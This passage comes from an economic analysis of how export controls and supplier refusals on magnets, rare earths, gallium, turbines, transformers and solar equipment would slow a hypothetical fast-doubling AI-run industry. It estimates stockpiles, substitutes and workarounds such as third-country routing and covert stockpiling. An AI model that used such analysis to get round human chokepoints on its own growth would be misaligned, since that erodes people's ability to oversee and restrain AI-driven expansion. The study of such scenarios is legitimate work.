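An advanced humanoid robot is expected to contain about 4 kilograms of these magnets, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*. Argus Media reports industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kilograms. Ten billion humanoids would use up 186 years of current world production, according to Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*. At 4 kilograms each, that implies current production of about 215,000 tonnes of magnets a year.

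Suppose that an AI-run industry starts with a million robots and doubles them every year.

| Year | Robots added | Magnets needed | Share of current world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 4,000 tonnes | 2% |
| 2 | 2 million | 8,000 tonnes | 4% |
| 3 | 4 million | 16,000 tonnes | 7% |
| 4 | 8 million | 32,000 tonnes | 15% |
| 5 | 16 million | 64,000 tonnes | 30% |
| 6 | 32 million | 128,000 tonnes | 60% |
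| 7 | 64 million | 256,000 tonnes | 119% |

If the industry could buy freely, magnets would not hold it back until about the sixth or seventh year. IDTechEx, a market research firm, forecasts world magnet output above 300,000 tonnes by 2034, which would delay the shortage by about another year. Without China, the robots would need more magnets in the third year than factories elsewhere make, which is about 13,000 tonnes, or 6% of the world total. A Japanese official put Japan's share alone at about 15% of the market for advanced magnets and alloys. That is hard to reconcile with the IEA's figures, and even if it is right, it would delay the shortage by only a year.

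The robots would also have to compete with other users. Ordinary factory robots, mostly arms bolted to the floor, used nearly 17,000 tonnes in 2025, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook*. Electric cars and wind turbines use far more.

Dysprosium would run short sooner if every robot motor had to operate at high temperatures. If dysprosium made up 3% of the magnet's weight, each robot would need 120 grams, and the 64 million robots of year 7 would need 7,700 tonnes. Extracting that much at Binder's ratio would mean processing one to two times as much rare earth as the world produced in 2024.

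### What happened when China began licensing

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. In May, China exported 1,239 tonnes of magnets, 74% less than a year earlier (Keen and Georges, 2026, *Rare earth supply bottlenecks set to persist in 2026*). Neodymium was not on the list, so part of this fall was probably due to delay and caution at the ports.

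Carmakers ran short within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift hatchback in Japan on 26 May, 52 days after the controls began, reportedly for lack of parts containing rare earths. European parts makers also closed production lines. The missing parts were often small, such as the motors in brakes, seats and steering, but carmakers can't finish a car without them.

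China ended the shortage itself when its commerce ministry began granting export licences, after American and Chinese negotiators agreed a truce in May and June. By December, monthly exports had reached 5,952 tonnes, more than before the controls. No manufacturer outside China had replaced the missing magnets by then. The episode is therefore a good measure of how much stock carmakers held, about seven weeks' worth, but it provides hardly any evidence of how long they would have needed to find another supplier.

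Exporters and buyers found ways around the rules. Some magnet makers replaced the restricted elements with holmium, which the April list did not cover. Others ground the powder more finely, which let them make magnets without heavy rare earths. These magnets work at about 150°C, which is good enough for many appliances but not always for cars or aircraft. Chinese firms also shipped magnets inside motors, because a bare magnet needed a licence and an assembled motor did not, according to Investing News Network's *China Issues First Streamlined Rare Earth Export Licenses*. An embargo on an AI-run industry would have to cover motors, and probably electric cars too, since someone can take the magnets out.

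In October 2025 the commerce ministry closed some of these gaps by adding five elements, including holmium, and putting controls on refining equipment. It also planned to require licences from December for foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of their value. The IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) describes the rules in detail. China suspended the rules for a year in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

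China has continued the export licensing it began in April 2025. In December 2025 at least three magnet makers received *general licences*, which let them ship to approved customers for a year without applying each time. Supply has since depended heavily on the buyer. The Chinese commerce ministry said in late 2026 that it would keep licensing exports to Europe whatever happened to its truce with the United States, according to Realtid's *Glädjebesked för EU* (2026). Japan, which had angered Beijing with remarks about defending Taiwan, received no dysprosium oxide or terbium oxide from China in 2026, according to Chinese customs figures.

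At the end of September 2026, dysprosium oxide cost about 16 times as much in Europe as in China, up from 7 times three months earlier, partly because American buyers were rushing to buy before a Pentagon ban on magnets containing Chinese material. Even so, at the September average of $3,500 a kilogram, the dysprosium for one robot would cost about $500. That is a small amount compared with Binder's $30,000 robot, so an AI-run industry could easily pay these prices.

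### Yttrium, a longer denial

Yttrium has come closest to a sustained cut-off. Its oxide is used in heat-resistant coatings, including those on turbine blades, and lines the chambers where chipmakers etch wafers with plasma. In the eight months after China's export controls began, it exported 17 tonnes of yttrium products to the United States, down from 333 tonnes in the eight months before, according to Telegraph India's *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*. Japan received about 18 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, down from 888 tonnes a year earlier, according to Dünya's *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026).

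Jacobs reported in *The world is running out of yttrium* that in late 2025, industry estimates of yttrium stocks outside China ranged from one to twelve months' use. One trader's stock had fallen from 200 tonnes to 5. By February 2026, two North American coating firms had temporarily paused production and some suppliers were rationing what they had, but engine makers had not yet cut output. In October, after nine months with almost no deliveries, Japanese officials still expected their stocks to last until about the end of the year.

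So users held out longer than one would have expected from their stocks alone. They cut waste, served their largest customers first and probably bought from traders with undisclosed holdings. High prices help with all of this. UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* gives a European price of $1.15 million a tonne, about 125 times the Chinese price. An industry that doubled every year would gain less from rationing, because its needs would double while it economised.

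The Australian company Lynas, the largest rare-earth producer outside China, plans to start making yttrium in Malaysia in 2028, three years after the controls began.

### Japan after 2010

Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths for longer than any other country. In 2010 it bought about 90% of its rare earths from China. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, and Japan arrested the captain. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still disagree about how complete the stoppage was.

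The Japanese government budgeted about ¥100 billion (more than $1 billion at the time) for mines abroad, recycling, stockpiles and research into substitutes. In 2011 a state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, which started its Malaysian refinery about two years later. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell to roughly 60% within a decade. Motor and magnet makers also learned to use less rare earth material, and the IEA estimates that this cut Japan's total demand to 30% below its 2010 level.

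Japan had much less success replacing China's supply of heavy rare earths. Lynas produced its first dysprosium oxide only in May 2025, and in small amounts, so Japan still lacked a full replacement after more than fifteen years and was exposed when China stopped deliveries in 2026.

An industry under a real embargo would move faster than Japan did. Japan's supplies from China resumed within months, and prices collapsed after 2011. The new mines struggled to make money, and the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Japanese buyers had little reason to pay extra for dysprosium from elsewhere while China's was cheap. Lynas took two or three years to go from its rescue to its first refined neodymium, which is a better guide to what a determined buyer can do, although Lynas already had a mine and a half-built refinery.

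### Gallium, germanium and antimony

Gallium, germanium and antimony have much smaller markets, and the industry that needs them could replace most of them more easily. Gallium goes into radar, LEDs and the compact power supplies of data centres. Germanium goes into infrared lenses and the cores of optical fibres. Antimony hardens the lead in batteries and ammunition and makes plastics less flammable.

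The world produced about 760 tonnes of raw gallium in 2024, 99% of it in China, according to the US Geological Survey. American factories use some 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, which would fit on one lorry. World germanium output is probably around 200 tonnes a year, and miners produced roughly 100,000 tonnes of antimony, about 60% of it in China.

Gallium and germanium are by-products of processing other materials. Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at about 50 grams a tonne, and builds up in the caustic liquid that refineries use to dissolve the ore. Refineries can recover it by passing the liquid through a resin that catches it. The world mines about 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, which contains around 22,500 tonnes of gallium, thirty times the amount recovered. Germanium comes mostly from the residues of zinc smelters and from coal ash.

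By-product supply worries governments because output depends on how much of the main metal is produced. The IEA says copper and zinc smelters outside China are under pressure because their ore-processing fees have fallen to zero or below. An AI-run industry would be less exposed if it built the recovery plants, since Binder's fastest-growing economy makes far more metal than today's and would have plenty of liquid and residue from which to recover these elements.

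China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. In December 2024 it banned sales of all three to the United States, and in February 2025 it also required licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

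The price of antimony more than quadrupled between early 2024 and mid-2025. In spring 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium nearly three times as much. By November foreign buyers were paying twelve times the Chinese price for gallium, according to Bloomberg figures in *Цены на китайские редкоземельные металлы за рубежом взлетели в десятки раз* (2026).

Antimony kept reaching the United States after China banned its export there in December 2024. Reuters found in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in almost the whole of the three previous years. Neither country mines much antimony, and both had become leading customers for Chinese exporters. The ban covered only one buyer, so traders moved the goods through third countries. A few willing middlemen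 are enough to do this with metals traded in tens of tonnes. Only a ban on all foreign buyers, or checks on where each shipment ends up, would stop it.

New supply is also closer than for rare earths. In October 2025 the aluminium producer Alcoa and its Japanese partners, with support from the American, Australian and Japanese governments, announced a plant to recover gallium at an existing refinery in Western Australia. It would produce about 100 tonnes a year, more than a tenth of world output, and they hoped to start within about a year. The remaining bottleneck is purification, because chip-grade gallium must be at least 99.9999% pure and only one or two companies make the equipment for the highest grades. The Belgian refiner Umicore now gets some of its germanium from an old slag heap in the Congo.

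Refineries everywhere also need sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur, to process copper, nickel, cobalt and rare earths. In 2026 fighting in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, a route for half the world's seaborne sulphur, and in May China restricted exports of the acid. At some refineries acid came to cost more than energy. An industry building its own refineries under embargo would have to secure acid too, though it can make it from the fumes of copper smelters.

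### Motors without rare-earth magnets

*Ferrite* magnets, made from iron oxide with a little strontium or barium, need no rare earths and come from many countries, but Binder estimates that they hold only about a tenth as much energy as neodymium magnets of the same volume. Ferrite is less dense, at about 4.9 grams per cubic centimetre against 7.5 for neodymium magnets. Replacing 4 kilograms of neodymium magnets in a robot with ferrite magnets that hold the same energy would take ten times the volume and about 26 kilograms of ferrite.

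That is a lot to add to a machine that weighs perhaps 60 kilograms, and the extra weight would matter most in the arms, where each motor has to carry the motors farther out. Engineers can avoid some of it by using smaller motors that spin faster and gearing them down, though this increases wear. A robot that stands at a bench, with heavy motors in its base and cables running to its hands, would be less affected than a walking one.

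Most machines other than robots can use motors without rare-earth magnets. The *induction motor*, invented in the 1880s, needs no magnets because currents in its rotor produce the magnetic field. It already drives most of the world's pumps, fans and conveyor belts. BMW sells electric cars whose motors use copper windings in place of magnets. Magnet-free motors are larger and waste more power at the low speeds and small sizes that robot joints need, but a machine tool bolted to the floor can tolerate both drawbacks. An industry cut off from China could save its neodymium for robots and use induction motors in everything else.

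It could also use less neodymium in each machine. Makers of industrial robots have been reducing the amount of magnet material per robot for commercial reasons. Shanghai Metals Market projects that in 2026 their output will rise 15% but their magnet use only 9%, a reduction of about 5% per robot.

Existing products are another source. An electric car contains one to two kilograms of neodymium magnets, so about three cars hold enough for one robot. Nearly 60 million electric cars were on the world's roads at the end of 2024, enough for around 20 million robots. The industry would have to get the cars from their owners, and taking them apart and remaking the magnets in the right shape would be a large job for an industry already short of robots.

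### Building refineries and magnet plants elsewhere

New mines outside China take about eight years on average from announcement to production, while refineries and magnet factories take less. Neo Performance Materials opened a magnet plant in Estonia in September 2025, a little over two years after starting construction, and MP Materials took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to commercial production in Texas. Three projects for heavy rare earths are due to reach commercial scale in 2027 or 2028, according to Shanghai Metals Market: the Lofdal mine in Namibia, a refining and recycling plant in south-western France, and an expansion by Lynas. Lofdal's owners have not yet decided to build it. Its planned output of 117 tonnes of dysprosium a year would supply about a million robots.

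Getting the machinery delays these projects more than constructing the buildings does. Very few firms outside China make casting machines for the magnet alloy, presses that align the powder or tanks for the separation stages, and the IEA says that delivery can take several years. China's October 2025 export rules also covered this equipment, so a full embargo would cut off both the magnets and the machines for making them. Refineries outside China cost from 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, but an AI-run industry could ignore the extra cost more easily than a company with shareholders.

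On current plans, the shortage outside China will last well into the 2030s. By 2035, planned factories outside China would make magnets containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year. A magnet is about 30% rare earth by weight, so that is about 60,000 tonnes of magnets, enough for 15 million robots a year if nobody else used any. The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would need about $60 billion over ten years.

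Private firms made these plans while worried about Chinese competitors cutting prices, and an AI-run industry could go faster. Its engineers could simulate the separation stages, test many extractants at once, and copy methods that Chinese plants have used for decades, many of which are in patents and textbooks. But the separation tanks would still take months to reach steady operation, and either the makers of presses and casting machines would have to expand or the industry would have to build these machines itself. Producing neodymium magnets in useful quantities would probably take two to three years if the industry already had ore. Dysprosium, which also needs new mines, would take perhaps a year or two longer.

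### Stock in hand and replacement time

The table compares these estimates with the stocks that users outside China seem to hold. All the estimates are rough, and the replacement times for gallium, germanium and antimony assume that the industry has access to smelters or alumina refineries.

| Material | Stock in hand | Replacement time | Ways to manage meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium magnets | Weeks to a few months | 2 to 3 years | Ferrite, induction motors, scrap |
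| Dysprosium and terbium | Months | 3 to 5 years | Fine-grained magnets, cooler motors |
| Yttrium | 1 to 12 months, more with rationing | About 3 years | Rationing, older coatings |
| Gallium | Probably months | 1 to 2 years | Silicon and silicon carbide power chips |
| Germanium | Probably months | 1 to 3 years | Recycling, other lens materials |
| Antimony | Probably months | 1 to 3 years | Other flame retardants, non-Chinese ore |

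An industry that doubles every year, holds half a year's supply of neodymium magnets at its current rate of use, and needs three years to make its own would run out in about five months. If every product needed these magnets, the industry would lose about 2.6 doublings. Substitutes would reduce that loss by an amount that depends on how well robots work with worse motors. Since robot-making is a small part of Binder's fastest-growing mix, the industry could build more robots to make up for their clumsiness.

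The loss would also be much smaller if the industry had bought ahead. Doubling a fleet of a million robots every year for three years would take magnets for seven million more, or 28,000 tonnes. Neodymium-praseodymium metal cost about $140 a kilogram in September 2026, and rare earths make up around 40% of a magnet's cost, so finished magnets would cost about $100 a kilogram and the whole reserve under $3 billion. Magnets keep for many years if they stay dry, but finished ones would only fit motors the industry had already designed. It might therefore prefer to stockpile alloy and build a magnet factory beforehand. Either purchase would be hard to hide from the Chinese authorities, because 28,000 tonnes is about half the weight of the magnets China exported in 2024.

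## Turbines, transformers and other power equipment

Robots, smelters and data centres all need electricity, and power capacity expands slowly. In Binder's transition model, utilities take about four years to double, including construction delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that American electricity production now uses about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. Suppliers who refused to sell power equipment would therefore hold back the part of the economy that already grows slowest.

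An industry that can't buy new power stations can keep running the ones it has, but if those broke down for lack of spare parts, everything connected to them would stop.

### Why so few firms make large gas turbines

A gas turbine works like a jet engine that turns a generator. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and lets the hot mixture expand through rows of spinning blades. A *combined-cycle* plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, and the best ones turn about 64% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Efficiency rises with the temperature of the mixture, which in the largest machines reaches the first blades at about 1,600°C, some 250°C above the blades' melting point.

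Air blown through channels inside each blade keeps the metal below that point, and a ceramic coating containing yttrium slows the flow of heat into the metal. The spin also pulls the blade outward with a force comparable to the weight of 100 tonnes. Hot metal under such a load slowly stretches, which engineers call *creep*. It stretches most easily along the boundaries between its crystal grains, so makers cast many of these blades as a single crystal. They pour molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mould and lower it slowly out of the furnace, so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the base lets only one crystal through, which grows to fill the mould. If a second crystal forms, the foundry scraps the blade.

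Rhenium, about 3% of many of these alloys, slows creep further. The world produces only about 60 tonnes of it a year, mostly as a by-product of copper and molybdenum, and about half comes from Chile. If a 400-megawatt turbine contains two tonnes of single-crystal castings, it needs 60 kilograms of rhenium. At that rate, 100 gigawatts of turbines, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors, would need 15 tonnes, a quarter of the world's yearly output. Hafnium, which strengthens grain boundaries and helps the coating stick, comes from purifying zirconium for nuclear reactors, which few plants do. Turbine makers can avoid most of the rhenium by casting blades whose grains all run lengthways. These creep somewhat faster than single crystals, but some large turbines already use them.

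A handful of foundries, led by the American companies Howmet and Precision Castparts, cast most of the West's hot blades, and they also supply jet-engine makers. Few forges have presses big enough for the largest turbine discs. A foundry or forge that refused to supply its parts could therefore halt turbine production, much as Zeiss could halt production of EUV machines.

China's experience gives some idea of how long replacement might take. Dongfang Electric spent thirteen years developing a 50-megawatt turbine, which entered commercial service in 2023. The largest Western and Japanese machines are more than ten times as powerful, although another Chinese group fired up a 300-megawatt design in 2024.

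### The queue for turbines

Three firms dominate the market: GE Vernova in the United States, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan and Siemens Energy in Germany, which will change its name to Omterra in January 2027. All three have sold years of production in advance.

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog reached 116 gigawatts in July 2026, and the company was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By October it expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract at the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance*. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, has since forecast 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027, which would mean the company had sold out through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*.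 GE Vernova plans to make 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, and even at that rate 150 gigawatts would take five years to build.

Siemens Energy had firm orders for about 60 gigawatts in spring 2026 and no free capacity until fiscal 2028, S&P Global reported. Including reservations, it expected 90 to 100 gigawatts by autumn. Its gas orders for the year to September rose 46% to €32.8 billion, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*. Rhein-Zeitung's *Energietechnik* puts its total order book, which includes grid equipment, at €164 billion, nearly four times its yearly revenue.

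Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines grew from 23 to 35 gigawatts, Penrod (2026) reported in August in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*. The company plans to spend a little over ¥100 billion ($635 million) to double its capacity between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030, according to 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), which relays an interview in Nikkei Asia. That is growth of 12% a year, much slower than the 30% ASML plans.

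The makers are holding back because they fear a glut, having expanded for a boom around 2000 that collapsed within a few years. Money is clearly not the obstacle, since a doubling costs $635 million. Strazik said that GE Vernova needs no further capital to meet current demand, even with customers reserving slots for 2032. An AI-run industry that intended to keep doubling would have no reason to worry about overcapacity, so once it knew how to make the parts, it could build turbine factories much faster than these firms do.

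### What a refusal by the turbine makers would cost

Gas turbines could not support the growth in Binder's model even if all three makers cooperated, so an AI-run industry would need other sources of power. American power stations generate about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year. Doubling that with turbines running 85% of the time would take about 590 gigawatts of turbines. Mitsubishi's American chief expects customers worldwide to order a little over 100 gigawatts in 2026. At that rate, doubling American generation alone would take nearly six years of the world's orders, and the makers deliver fewer turbines than they sell. The makers are also sold out, so, like ASML, they would lose little revenue by refusing one buyer.

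The industry would start with some spare generating capacity. American gas plants have about 500 gigawatts of capacity and run at little more than 40% of it on average. At 80% they would produce about 1,600 terawatt-hours more, over a third of the country's present electricity output, if pipelines could deliver the gas. If demand for power doubled every four years, this extra output would cover the growth for a little under two years.

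Refusing to service existing turbines looks like a stronger measure. Service contracts make up $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion order book, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. The hottest blades typically last about 24,000 hours, or 2.7 years of continuous running. But operators can stretch that a long way, because creep depends very strongly on temperature. Engineers estimate it with the *Larson–Miller* rule. For a given load,

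T (20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

where T is the metal's temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero, and t is the number of hours until it breaks. A blade that lasts 24,000 hours at 1,150 K lasts about 50,000 hours at 1,135 K. Running the metal 15°C cooler thus doubles its life, and burning a little less gas to achieve this would probably cost under a tenth of the turbine's output. Cracks from starting and stopping, and corrosion of the coating, would still wear blades out. Even so, withholding spares would reduce the output of existing plants gradually over several years, and careful operators could avoid a sudden collapse.

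The same rule lets developers of new blades shorten creep tests. A blade that lasts 24,000 hours at 1,150 K breaks after about 270 hours at 1,250 K, so a laboratory can test 2.7 years of creep in 11 days. Engineers trust such results less the further they extrapolate, and only running a complete turbine for thousands of hours will reveal faults like vibration. But waiting for creep tests probably took up less than half of Dongfang's thirteen years. With foundries working on many variants at once, an AI-run industry might make a modest turbine in three to five years.

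### Transformers

Electricity loses less energy on its way through a cable at high voltage, so each power station needs transformers to raise the voltage and each city or factory needs more to lower it again. A transformer has two coils of wire around an iron core. Current in one coil magnetises the core back and forth, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the other. The voltage across a coil is

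V = 4.44 f N B A

where f is the number of cycles a second, N the number of turns of wire, B the peak strength of the magnetic field in the core, measured in teslas, and A the core's cross-section. Makers want a large B, because it allows a smaller core.

A transformer's core can weigh over 100 tonnes and consists of thin, stacked sheets of *grain-oriented electrical steel*, which magnetises very easily in one direction. Mills add silicon to the steel, then roll and bake it in several stages until nearly all the crystals line up along the sheet. About a dozen companies worldwide can make it. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only one in the United States, and Chinese mills make more than half of the world's supply.

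Large transformers are slow to build partly because nearly every one is custom designed for the voltages at its site and the limits of the bridges on the route there. Workers wind paper-wrapped copper by hand, which can take weeks, then dry the whole assembly in a vacuum oven, since damp paper fails at high voltage. In 2025 American buyers waited on average about two and a half years for a large transformer, and nearly three for the type that connects a power station to the grid. Most of that time is spent waiting for a factory slot. A factory with a free slot can usually finish a large transformer in less than a year.

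Transformer makers are expanding too. Siemens Energy plans to spend about €2 billion to double its transformer capacity by fiscal 2028, according to Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Investor presentation summary*. The company is putting €220 million into its Nuremberg factory. GE Vernova bought the transformer maker Prolec in February 2026 and expects further investment there to raise output significantly in 2028.

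Dozens of companies in Europe, China, South Korea, India and elsewhere make large transformers, so a transformer embargo would need many more participants than a turbine embargo. Some components come from fewer firms. One of these firms is Trench, which GE Vernova agreed to buy in October for $9 billion. Trench makes *bushings*, the insulated sleeves through which a live conductor enters a transformer's metal tank, and its components are in most of the world's high-voltage direct-current lines. Bushings are an example of the obscure parts that Collier asked Cotra about.

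One option for an industry that could not buy large transformers would be to build them with ordinary silicon steel, as every transformer maker did before the 1930s. A 300-megawatt transformer might have a 100-tonne core of oriented steel, working at 1.7 teslas and losing about 1 watt per kilogram. Ordinary steel might work at 1.4 teslas, so the core would need a 21% larger cross-section to carry the same flux and might weigh 125 tonnes. At 3 watts per kilogram it would lose 375 kilowatts instead of 100, which is only about an eighth of a per cent of the power passing through. Utilities pay for the better steel because the savings add up over forty years, but those savings would hardly matter to an industry that doubles every year.

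An AI-run industry could also use many small transformers in place of one large one. A transformer's weight grows roughly as the three-quarters power of its capacity, so ten 30-megawatt units weigh about 10 × (1/10)^0.75, or 1.8 times, as much as a single 300-megawatt unit. Small transformers suit assembly lines and are ready sooner. If the industry built its plants beside its power stations, it would also need fewer long high-voltage lines.

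A third option is to raise the frequency, f. A *solid-state transformer* uses power chips to switch the current thousands of times a second, which allows a tiny core. GE Vernova has an order from a cloud company for a 6-megawatt one. These devices are new and expensive, and they depend on chips, though ordinary chip factories can make those.

Human builders are also short of labour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away*, reports an estimate by the investment arm of Goldman Sachs that the industry needs about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030, including 207,000 specialists who take three or four years to train. Goldman's paper recommends investing in power equipment, so the firm has some reason to stress the shortage. If an AI-run industry had robots able to wind coils and work safely on high-voltage lines, it could copy the skill from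 one robot to the next. That would remove one of the main reasons grids expand slowly today, but it would not help a surge that relied on human workers.

### Growing on solar panels and batteries

The main way to avoid relying on turbine makers is to use power sources without turbines, such as solar panels. Solar panels have no moving parts and no superalloys. They are made mostly from silicon, glass, aluminium and copper, with a little silver, and the most common batteries for storing power use lithium, iron, phosphate and graphite. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow on each source of power, assuming emergency running and projected 2030 costs for the alternatives. The table converts those growth rates to doubling times.

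| Power source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Doublings lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-heavy mix | 0.79 | 0.88 years | none |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.02 years | 0.16 |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.07 years | 0.20 |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years | 0.30 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years | 0.42 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.49 |

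So the switch to solar and batteries would cost about half a doubling a year, or one and a half over three years. Construction delays narrow the gap, since waiting costs a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. With delays of about five weeks for equipment and half a year for buildings, Binder's fossil rate falls from 0.79 to 0.66. If every kind of capital took the same time τ to come into use, the slower rate g would satisfy

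g e^(gτ) = g₀

where g₀ is the rate without delays. A τ of 0.27 years reproduces Binder's fall to 0.66, and the same τ lowers the solar-and-battery rate from 0.45 to about 0.40. The doubling times become 1.05 and 1.7 years, and the loss falls to 0.37 of a doubling a year.

In his solar figures, Binder also assumes a harsher constraint than an embargo on turbines. He replaces all fossil fuel, including the petrol in lorries and the coal in furnaces, which raises demand for electricity by 42%. An industry denied turbines could still burn oil in its lorries and build coal-fired power stations, whose steam turbines run at around 600°C and do not need single-crystal blades. Coal pollutes heavily, but that might not deter an AI-run industry.

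Even without an embargo, the industry would not keep growing at 0.79 doublings a year for long. Binder estimates that people have extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and that doubling the world's capital stock would take that to 70 or 80%. An economy five times today's size would need more oil than remains, and gas would run out at eight to ten times today's size. If rising extraction costs lowered the fossil rate to 0.58, switching to solar and batteries would slow growth by only 0.19 doublings a year. The embargo would mostly force the industry to switch a few years earlier than it would have had to anyway.

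The table may be too favourable to solar, because each row is for a grid that runs on a single source, and Binder leaves out extra storage, transmission and backup. Panels in a sunny place deliver about a quarter of their full output on average, so batteries that hold four hours of full output hold about sixteen hours of average use. That is enough for a night but not for a week of cloud. The industry could build extra panels, stop the plants that tolerate interruption, or keep some engines in reserve.

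Purpose-built gas engines of 10 to 20 megawatts could replace turbines. They convert nearly half of their fuel's energy into electricity, and they have cast-iron cylinders and hardly any superalloy. Car engines would also work for a while. Three million of them, each running a generator at 30 kilowatts, would supply 90 gigawatts, close to a year's worth of turbine orders, and car factories build more than 60 million engines a year. The engines would burn about twice as much gas as a good power station for the same electricity, and would wear out within a year or so. Firms already turn retired aircraft engines into generators of around 48 megawatts, and some American data centres run on diesel generators.

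Smaller turbines would not be much easier to buy than large ones. According to 凤凰网, the chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries told Nikkei Asia that orders for its small and medium turbines stretch about five years ahead. An AI-run industry would have to build such turbines itself or take them from other uses.

### Who makes the panels

Solar panels and batteries come mainly from China, so using them to avoid other suppliers would mean depending on Chinese ones instead. In 2024 China had more than 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity at every stage of panel production and about 97% for silicon wafers. It made about four-fifths of lithium-ion battery cells and nearly all the iron-phosphate material used in the cheaper ones. The export rules that Beijing announced and then suspended in autumn 2025 covered some batteries and battery materials as well as rare earths.

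Solar panels are a larger and faster-growing source of new electricity than turbines, so an American AI-run industry would lose more energy if it were cut off from Chinese panels than if it were cut off from turbines. The roughly 600 gigawatts of panels installed worldwide in 2024 generate about 900 terawatt-hours a year. The 100 gigawatts of turbines ordered in a year would generate about 750 terawatt-hours if they ran 85% of the time.

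The industry would also recover faster from a loss of solar panels than from a loss of turbine blades. Factories that assemble cells and panels take a year or two to build, and plants that purify silicon take two or three. The processes are well known, and several countries already have such factories, though most buy Chinese wafers. The American company First Solar makes around 20 gigawatts of panels a year from cadmium and tellurium, without silicon wafers. Modern panels generate as much energy as was used to make them in about a year, which limits their growth rate to roughly 1.0 a year, well above Binder's rate for solar with batteries. Batteries would take longer to replace, because nearly every step from refining graphite to coating electrodes is concentrated in China. Three years seems a reasonable guess.

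If Chinese and Western suppliers both refused, an industry outside China would have to rely for two or three years on its existing plants, coal, engines and whatever panels it could make. It would use up the spare third of its gas plants' capacity in just under two years, about when its first panel factories opened. Its power supply would keep growing, though slowly, and halfway through the decade of growth that Binder models, the industry would be making its own equipment. Denying it power equipment would therefore lengthen its doubling time. A fair estimate is that it would lose between 0.2 and 0.5 of a doubling a year, plus perhaps one doubling at the start if panels and batteries were also unavailable.

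A Western embargo on power equipment would barely affect an industry in China. It would have most of the world's production of solar panels, batteries and electrical steel, several makers of steam turbines for coal plants, and enough experience with gas turbines to build modest ones.

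## Ball bearings, oil and rubber in the Second World War

The replacement times in the preceding sections are estimates for an industry that does not exist yet. In the Second World War, large economies actually did suddenly lose inputs that their leaders thought indispensable. Early in 1942 Japan captured the territory that produced most of the world's natural rubber, and the United States built an industry to make synthetic rubber. In 1943 American bombers attacked the town that made half of Germany's ball bearings, and German arms production kept rising. In 1944 they attacked the plants that made Germany's aviation fuel, and within months German aircraft were short of fuel.

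Much of the evidence on Germany comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose team of about 1,150 civilians and soldiers followed the Allied armies into Germany. They collected factory records and questioned surviving officials, including Albert Speer, the armaments minister from 1942.

### Olson on essential goods

In the early 1960s the American economist Mancur Olson asked why attacks on an enemy's supplies so often disappointed their planners. His answer, which the economic historian Mark Harrison summarises in a VoxEU column, was that planners look for essential goods, when only some uses of a good are essential. A rich country, for example, bakes wheat into bread and cakes and feeds some of it to pigs. If wheat runs short, people can give up the cakes and most of the pigs without starving. The country can also move workers and machines from less important jobs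 into replacing what it has lost.

Britain's food supply was one of Olson's main examples. Before the war, Britain got nearly two-thirds of its calories from abroad. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first nine months of the war, yet the calories each person ate hardly changed. The government never rationed bread or potatoes during the war.

Olson also criticised planners who chose targets with Leontief's input-output tables. Those tables, like Binder's growth model, assume that each good needs its inputs in fixed proportions. That assumption already implies that losing one good would cripple an economy, so the tables cannot be used as evidence that it would.

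He did not think economies could replace everything. Substitution works best when an economy is rich, so that each good has many unimportant uses, and when enough of the supply survives for the important ones. The three wartime cases test both conditions.

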